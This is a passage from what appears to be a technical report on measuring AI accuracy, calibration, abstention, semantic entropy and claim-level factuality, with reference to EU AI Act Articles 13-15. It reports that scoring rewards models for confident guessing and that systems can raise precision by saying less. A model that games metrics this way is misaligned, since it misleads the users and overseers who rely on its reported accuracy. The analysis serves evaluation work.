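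The models were overconfident on hard tasks, such as the logic puzzles, and most were underconfident on easy ones, such as the science trivia. The average hides this pattern, which psychologists also see in people. To test it properly, the researchers built a task called LifeEval. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model then guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability, so the test needs no judge, and the researchers can vary the difficulty without changing the subject.

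| Guess must be right to within | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error, at 0.025, and Claude Haiku 3 had the highest, at 0.267. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

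The link between calibration and difficulty matters for anyone who has to declare a figure. A provider that measures calibration on tidy CVs may find its system slightly underconfident, while a customer with badly scanned CVs gets a system that is overconfident. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses such as "maybe", so the results leave out some of the uncertainty the models expressed.

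The July 2026 benchmark *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts each unusable response as a random guess at 25% confidence, because excluding them would favour models that refuse hard questions. It put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. A quarter were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The others tested spatial reasoning, calculation and recall of exact words from well-known books.

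Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting and 0.141 at its low setting. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small but recent model, came last at 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The researchers compare these results with a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%. Five models scored worse than that, but this doesn't prove they are badly calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But a perfectly calibrated model can't score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

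By the same calculation, the human volunteer was apparently better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at knowing which answers to doubt, though one person is a very small sample. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5% confidence. Varying the confidence from question to question roughly halved that score. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7%, but varying its confidence lowered that score by only 28%.

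Both studies use questions with fixed options or a known probability, because those are easy to mark. They provide little evidence of how well calibrated a model is when it summarises a CV. The makers of the tested models have also released newer ones since.

### Answering only when confident

Confidence is more useful if the system can decline to answer, or pass the question to a person, when its confidence is below a threshold. This "reject option" goes back at least to 1970, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). Coverage measures the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk measures the share of those answers that are wrong.

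If system A from the first example answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 30%. If it answers only when its confidence is 90%, its coverage falls to 50% and its risk to 20%. Plotting risk against coverage for every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it is better. System B can only answer all the questions, with a risk of 30%, or none. The curve therefore shows a difference between the two systems that ECE misses. It does not measure calibration, however, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. If A stated 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 60%, its curve would be the same.

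*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) stresses that accuracy on the answered questions and coverage, the share of questions answered, are each insufficient alone. A provider could raise that accuracy by having its system decline more often. To compare two systems fairly, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts one system's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their risk.

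The gain depends on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares self-checking, in which a model verifies its own answer, with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On school science questions, a small Qwen model's error rate at 80% coverage was 36.9% with the average log-probability and 27.1% with self-checking. If the error rate had to stay within 10%, the model could answer under 1% of the questions with the average log-probability and 46% with self-checking. On questions about popular misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and the summed log-probability of the tokens did better than both, at 37.5%. Presumably the model repeats the same misconceptions when it checks its answer.

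A provider can also start from a target, such as an error rate of at most 5% among the answers given. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for this:

1. Collect a set of questions with marked answers and a measure of uncertainty for each.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the error rate among the answers that the system would give.
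3. Calculate an upper confidence bound for that rate, to allow for luck.
4. Choose the threshold that lets through the most answers while the bound stays within the target.

Step 3 matters when the test set is small, because a system that makes no errors in 100 accepted answers could still have a true error rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee assumes that the customer's questions resemble the test questions.

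### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argued in September 2025 that this is partly why language models still produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. A right answer usually earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so over time they favour models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. At least two of those nine, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, are in the current COMPL-AI suite.

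The results of two OpenAI models show how much the scoring can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Selective risk | 57% | 79% |

By plain accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

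The proposed remedy is a penalty for errors, and the right size follows from a short calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost L points and "I don't know" earn 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a target t, set t = L / (1 + L), which gives

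L = t / (1 − t)

At a target of 75%, a wrong answer has to cost 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. A target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% to a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version that appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.)

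With a penalty of 3, system A should give only its answers at 90% confidence, which would score 40 − 10 × 3 = 10 points. Answering everything would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20. System B is never more than 70% sure, so it declines every question and scores 0. A's overconfidence does no harm here, because the 75% target is below both its stated confidence of 90% and its true accuracy of 80%. With a target of 85%, the penalty is about 5.7, and A would still answer those 50 questions but score about −17.

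Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, so that the test measures whether a model adapts to it. They call this an "open rubric" and tried it in February 2026 on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers differ. The first two columns below give plain accuracy without a stated rubric, and the last two give the average score with a stated penalty of 1.

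| | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with remedy | Score, plain | Score, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when errors were penalized. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a program that always declined to answer, which would score zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the prompt included that threshold. The experiment used default settings and was not meant to rank the models.

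Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to normal use. Their scheme also treats all errors as equally bad. They would prefer a penalty that reflects the real harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and the user. This is less of a problem for a high-risk system, because its provider must already define an intended purpose and analyse the risks. The provider could use that analysis to decide how many correct summaries should offset one that contains an invented degree.

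### What calibration can do for Articles 13 to 15

None of these articles mentions calibration, but it could help a provider with each of them.

Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy level and, where applicable, to help the deployer interpret the output. A provider that displays confidence values could add a table showing how often the system was right at each confidence level. A recruiter who reads that answers marked "90%" were right 80% of the time in testing can allow for the difference, even if nobody corrects the system.

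Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and low confidence is an obvious trigger for human review. Suppose a recruiter can check half of system A's 100 answers and corrects every error she sees. If she checks the 50 answers at 60% confidence, she removes 20 of the 30 errors. With system B she would have to pick at random, removing 15 on average. System A's ten remaining errors are all in unchecked answers with a stated confidence of 90%. Article 14 specifically addresses people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and a high confidence value could well strengthen that tendency.

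Under Article 15, declining to answer could count as one of the technical measures against errors. But the declared accuracy then needs a coverage figure beside it, giving the share of questions the system answers. A customer who is told that system A is "80% accurate" also needs to know that it leaves half of the questions for someone else to answer.

Calibration cannot replace the accuracy level. A system that is wrong 60% of the time and always states 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but few employers would want it. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always states 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error.

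As with accuracy, an overall calibration figure can hide differences between groups. Suppose a system states 80% confidence for every applicant, and is right for 82% of a group that makes up nine tenths of the pool and for 62% of the rest. It is calibrated overall but overconfident by 18 points for the smaller group. If files go to a person only when confidence is below 75%, no one will review that group's files. A provider that relies on confidence to trigger review should therefore check calibration for the same groups as in its Annex IV accuracy figures.

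## Semantic entropy: do repeated answers mean the same thing?

An evaluator can check whether a model's repeated answers agree without access to its probabilities, but needs a rule for deciding when two wordings mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed such a rule and a measure based on it, called semantic entropy. It is low when the answers share one meaning and high when they spread over many.

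### From ten answers to one number

The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness switched on.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither can be true without the other. A separate language model decides this. It reads the question along with the answers, because the single word "Paris" entails nothing by itself.
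3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the total probability of group c. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 if these are treated as three different answers and 0.33 if the first two are grouped together.

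In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues added a version for models that don't reveal probabilities. In this version, P(c) is the number of answers in the group divided by the total number of answers. They found that it works about as well.

Suppose a legal assistant is asked ten times how long someone has to appeal against a decision. Seven answers amount to "30 days", two to "one month" and one to "14 days", all in different words. The count-only version gives

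SE = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The assistant would look completely unsure, although most of its answers mean the same thing. Ten answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of 0, even if all ten are wrong.

The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so it is 0.80 whether the assistant displays "30 days" or "14 days". The provider therefore also has to decide which answer the user sees. In their tests, Farquhar and colleagues generated one extra answer with very little randomness and judged the model by that answer.

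### The *Nature* experiment

Researchers usually assess such scores by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which AESIA's police example used to compare classifiers. For error detection, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open model from Meta, and reported an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, which has questions about a given passage. On TriviaQA, ten samples had 3.9 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The marking was crude, because an answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3, and a sentence that reverses a legal duty can score 0.96 on that metric.

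Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2024, with better marking. They tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple mathematics. The models answered in full sentences. GPT-3.5 grouped the answers, and GPT-4 marked them against reference answers, with checks against human judgement.

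| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), the model's check of its own answer | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy of the wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The result was stable across model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81. The trained classifier did well on the kind of questions it had learned from and badly on others. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage for a provider whose customers ask unpredictable questions. But the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers, because otherwise the models would have made too few mistakes to study. These conditions are quite different from those of an assistant that looks up its answers in a database.

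### Long answers

Two long texts almost never mean exactly the same, so the method does not work on a whole biography or CV summary. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the text. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 minor public figures and break them down into 150 factual claims, of which 45 turned out to be wrong. For each claim, the procedure was:

1. Have a model write six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
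2. Have GPT-4 answer each question three times.
3. Calculate the semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim.
4. Average the results over the six questions.

This method ranked wrong claims above right ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But P(True) was slightly better if the system could discard more than about a fifth of the claims. The main source of errors was the question-writing step, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

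The procedure needs 18 extra answers per claim, or nearly 130 for an average biography of seven claims. Running it in a recruiter's tool that summarises hundreds of CVs a day would be expensive.

### Weaker results since then

Some later tests support the method. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, even though it gave each token a probability close to 1. Five sampled answers to the question were D, A, B, D and C, which gives an entropy of 1.33 nats. That was above the threshold, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered it correctly.

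Most of the larger comparisons are less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 ways of detecting errors on the same answers from four open models. These are the AUROC figures for question answering:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
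| Perplexity of the answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |

Perplexity, which needs only one answer, beat semantic entropy on all four models. On summaries, semantic entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56, little better than guessing. This is unsurprising because the method needs single statements, but it makes semantic entropy unsuitable for a whole CV summary.

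Two other papers found similar figures. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595, though it promotes a rival method that scored up to 0.825. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), whose tests include GPT-5.2, concludes that the benefit depends on the dataset and the metric.

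None of these exactly repeats the *Nature* experiment. Li and colleagues and *The Confidence Manifold* both took five samples per question instead of ten, and neither used GPT-3.5 to group the answers.

### The grouping model

The choice of grouping model probably explains much of the gap. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment, and checked 300 of its decisions by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, but many later studies use small entailment models because they need little computing power.

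Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that the entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". General-purpose sentence encoders made the opposite error, giving 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other, because most of the words matched.

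Hoche and colleagues then trained a small model specifically to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact. With this model in place of the usual one, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of models and datasets, some of which involved images. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.58 to 0.84, about what Kuhn and colleagues had reported. Comparing the answers to one question took 0.03 seconds instead of 1.2, not counting the time to generate them.

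Other researchers have replaced the groups with degrees of similarity. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) calculates an entropy from the similarity between every pair of answers. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) also compares answers in pairs, and proves that the count-only version is the special case in which two answers are either fully alike or not alike at all. In Hoche and colleagues' tests, kernel language entropy reached 0.68 with the usual entailment model and 0.76 with theirs. Better grouping therefore helped semantic entropy more than the finer formula did.

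The appeal deadline shows how much depends on the grouping:

| How the ten answers are grouped | Sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days", "one month" and "14 days" kept apart | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| "30 days" and "one month" merged | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| "30 days" split from "30 days after the letter arrives" | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |

Treating "30 days" and "one month" as the same answer would be sensible in everyday conversation, but it could be a serious error for an appeal against a decision of 31 January, since one month usually ends on 28 February and 30 days end on 2 March. Farquhar and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which their system separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. A provider should have people who know the field check a sample of the groupings, because no general-purpose model can be relied on to identify which differences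 matter in a given use.

### Temperature

The temperature used for sampling also changes the score, because a model's answers vary more at higher temperatures. Suppose the assistant's probabilities for the three deadlines are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and one token decides between them. The same model's entropy is then 0.35 at temperature 0.5, 0.80 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2.

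Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a sampling temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found the method not particularly sensitive to such details. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even if a change in temperature shifts every score. Results based on a fixed threshold are far more sensitive to these shifts. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* finds that fixed temperatures produce badly calibrated confidence in meanings, and recommends tuning the temperature instead.

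### Cost, probes and reasoning models

*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) reports that semantic entropy adds 5 to 10 times the computation of a single answer. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes 12,000 to 23,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. At that length, ten samples would take 120,000 to 230,000 tokens for one question about a deadline.

A semantic entropy probe requires less computation. It is a small classifier that predicts the entropy from the model's internal states during a single answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that the probes beat classifiers trained directly on right and wrong answers, but did not match methods that required ten times as much computation. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the probe did better than semantic entropy itself on three of the four models, by 0.185 on Llama 3.1 8B. An approximation should not normally beat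 the thing it approximates, so either five samples measured the entropy poorly or the probe also picked up other signs of error. Probes need the model's internal states, which a firm with a licence for a closed model cannot access.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, a measure closely related to semantic entropy. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so errors in grouping answers by meaning had little effect. The table gives the average AUROC for three open models.

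| | Stated confidence, 1 run | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Law (part of humanities) | 0.574 | 0.614 | 0.668 | 0.654 |

In the three broad fields, combining agreement between two runs with the model's stated confidence worked better than measuring agreement alone over eight runs. Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may already weigh and discard alternatives within one run, so further runs may add less. Law was among the weakest subjects on every measure. It was also the only humanities subject where agreement was clearly more informative than stated confidence.

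### Errors that repeat

The main objection to semantic entropy is that a model can be consistently wrong, which is a problem for any measure of agreement. Suppose a new law has cut the appeal deadline from 30 days to 14, but the model learned from older texts. It may answer "30 days" ten times out of ten and get an entropy of 0, the best possible score.

The inventors accept this limitation. They designed the method for what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from run to run. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). They argued at the time that confabulations were common. The AUROC of 0.790 was measured on errors of every kind, and the method could hardly have scored so well if most of those errors had been consistent.

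That defence may get weaker as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's main answer all had the same wrong meaning. On such errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition. More importantly, across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

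Suppose a small model makes 20 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large model makes 5 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors. The large model makes half as many errors, but semantic entropy cannot detect two thirds of them, compared with one third of the small model's.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take the objection further, arguing that most uncertainty measures for language models only sort answers into clusters and therefore measure consistency instead of correctness. They also show that the measures disagree. They compared the 10% of answers that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the 10% that P(True) rated most uncertain, and the overlap was 0.08 (the number of answers on both lists divided by the number on either). That means about 15% of the answers on each list were also on the other, when chance alone would give 10%. This is a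 good reason not to trust a single measure, but measures that detect different errors can work well together, as the combined scores in the test by Del and colleagues suggest.

One reply to the objection is to check the answers with a different model. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of a larger Llama model. They had a second model read each answer and trained a classifier on the second model's internal states. On one Qwen model's self-consistent errors in science questions, a classifier trained on the Qwen model's own states reached an AUROC of 0.825, while one trained on the larger Llama model's states reached 0.874. A firm could use this method with a closed product, since only the second model has to be open, but it would need answers already marked right or wrong to train the classifier.

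*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no training. It takes two answers from each of five models and measures how far the tested model's answers differ in meaning from the whole set. For the same number of samples, this ranked errors better than measuring one model's agreement with itself. It helped most on questions with a single correct answer, such as a legal deadline. It will not help if all five models learned an outdated deadline from the same websites. The only safe way to catch that error is to compare the answer with the current law.

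### From a ranking to an error rate

An entropy of 0.80 only ranks an answer as riskier than one at 0.33. It does not give the probability that the answer is wrong. A provider therefore cannot declare a semantic entropy or an AUROC as its accuracy level under Article 13.

It can get a figure by testing the system on labelled data. Suppose it runs 1,000 representative questions, takes ten samples of each, and has people mark the answer that users would see. (The numbers are invented.)

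| Entropy | Answers | Wrong | Let through up to this level | Error rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 24 | 600 | 4.0% |
| Above 0, up to 0.6 | 150 | 18 | 750 | 5.6% |
| Above 0.6, up to 1.0 | 130 | 39 | 880 | 9.2% |
| Above 1.0 | 120 | 69 | 1,000 | 15.0% |

With a threshold of 0.6, the system would answer 75% of the questions and pass the rest, including the one about the appeal deadline, to a person. The provider could then declare that the system answers 75% of questions and gets 5.6% of those wrong. Allowing for chance, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. If the provider chose the threshold by looking at this table, it should measure the error rate again on new questions.

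No threshold can bring the error rate below 4%, because the 24 wrong answers in the first row have the lowest possible entropy. A use that requires an error rate of 1% needs another safeguard.

The AUROC in this example is about 0.82, if answers in the same row count as ties. As in AESIA's police example, it does not depend on how common errors are. Doubling the number of wrong answers in every row, while keeping the number of right ones the same, would leave the AUROC at 0.82 but raise the error rate at the 0.6 threshold from 5.6% to 10.6%. Farquhar and colleagues also report "rejection accuracy", the accuracy on the most confident share of the questions, and Hamidieh and colleagues report accuracy with 90% and 80% of the questions answered. Those measures are much closer than the AUROC to what a customer needs.

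The declared figure holds only for the settings used to measure it, so the technical file should give the number of samples, the temperature, the grouping model, the threshold and the rule for choosing the displayed answer. Replacing the grouping model with a better one could change which answers pass the threshold even if the main model stays the same, so the provider would have to repeat the test. Since Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, an unannounced update by the supplier of either model is a risk.

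None of the European rules and guides discussed so far proposes semantic entropy, although it could provide the measure of uncertainty that AESIA recommends for every output. AESIA's promotion example is closer to the method of Hamidieh and colleagues, because both use several models. The draft ISO/IEC 23282 has no heading for semantic entropy, and outsiders can't check the general accuracy standard.

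## Checking long answers claim by claim

Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into single claims to measure semantic entropy. A tester can also look up each claim in a source and report the share that the source supports. Customers can easily understand a result such as "the CV supports 85% of the claims in the summary".

### FActScore and its successors

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Whole sentences would have been too crude a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score of one biography is

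f = supported facts / all facts

and a system's FActScore is the average of f over the biographies it agreed to write. Irrelevant facts count as unsupported.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI (with web search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Declined to answer | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

These systems, now long out of date, made more errors towards the end of a biography. A test with short answers may therefore still overstate a system's accuracy on long ones.

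The score rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these assumptions. CV summaries meet them less well, because a claim like "strong leadership skills" is open to dispute and some facts in a CV matter more than others. Support also doesn't guarantee truth, since a summary that repeats an applicant's false claim agrees fully with the CV.

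Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version, which came within 2% of the human scores. Later tools search the web and handle other subjects. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2024. SAFE rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own, drops irrelevant ones and looks up the rest. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, reads the neighbouring sentences for context, and compares each claim with ten search results.

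### A system can score higher by saying less

Suppose a CV summary contains 20 claims and the CV supports 17 of them. Its precision is 17/20, or 85%. Recruiters had listed 24 facts that a good summary needs, and the 17 supported claims cover 17 of these. Recall is therefore 17/24, or 71%. If the system kept only the claims it was surest of, its precision would rise:

| | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
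|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary | 20 | 17 | 85% | 71% | 0.77 |
| Eight surest claims | 8 | 8 | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| One sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% | 4% | 0.08 |

FActScore measures only precision, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. SAFE and VeriScore add a rough form of recall. They set K, the number of supported claims a full answer should contain, and calculate recall as S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the actual answer. F1@K combines this recall with precision.

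Amatya and colleagues found an example of the problem when they retrained a small Llama model with five methods meant to make it more factual. One method taught the model to answer in a few words. The biographies it then wrote had the highest precision of all, 37% compared with 35% for the original model, but contained an average of 0.4 supported claims instead of 12. Their recall was 2%, and their F1@K was the lowest in the test.

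A fixed K has two weaknesses. It is usually based on the typical number of claims in the tested models' answers, and choosing different models changed the F1@K of identical answers by more than 0.1. A fixed K also gives credit for any true claim, including padding. About two fifths of the long answers contained supported claims that did not address the request, and removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. A list of required facts, like the recruiters' 24, avoids both problems, but somebody has to write one for every test CV.

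Other choices matter just as much:

- **The source.** Checking the biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.
- **The splitting.** Two runs of the same software produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.
- **Empty answers.** On one dataset, the terse model's precision was 10% if answers without any claims counted as zero and 78% if the tester left them out.
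- **The average.** The original model's biographies had 27.6 claims on average, 12.0 of them supported. That is 43% of all claims, but the average precision per biography was 35%.

Each of these choices could change the results more than the training methods did. A provider that declares a precision of 85% should therefore record the choices in the technical file, much as the draft ISO/IEC 23282 requires for BLEU.

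### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

For a summariser, the most relevant recent benchmark is FACTS Grounding, which tests whether long answers stick to a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, and the best model at the time scored 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version with new judges, so the old and new scores are not comparable. It also averages the new version's score with scores from three other tests, which cover images, factual recall and web search.

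| | Grounding, version 2 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 52.0% |

Newer models were not always better at grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, so a provider that routinely upgrades its model could make its product less accurate. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at the top of the live leaderboard with an average of 67.7%. That is below Gemini 3 Pro's figure in the table, so the two averages are probably not directly comparable.

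The grounding scores look low partly because a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If each claim had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims would pass only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Cheng and colleagues also fail answers that are too vague to be useful, such as "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too." This makes it harder for a model to raise its score by saying less.

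OpenAI reports shares of claims instead. In 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a document describing its tests of the model, included these results for real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on:

| | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
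| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model made fewer errors by saying less. The main version of GPT-5 made fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but also fewer correct ones, so shorter answers may explain part of its improvement. This format would suit a declaration under Article 13 quite well.

Error rates also depend on the tools a model can use. On FActScore's biography task, OpenAI measured an error rate of 1.0% for the thinking version with browsing and 3.7% without it. A provider whose product has no web access should not quote the 1.0% figure.

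Such claims have become harder to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra gives the maximum score "at any effort". Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the model's system card does not always explain the evaluations properly. A maximum may be fair for comparing models at their best, but Article 13 calls for the accuracy that a customer can expect. Even scores on the same test may not be comparable. *Thomson* (2026) reports a FACTS Grounding score from three judges that its developers chose, so that score is not on the same scale as the leaderboard.

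### Deleting doubtful claims until the rest is right

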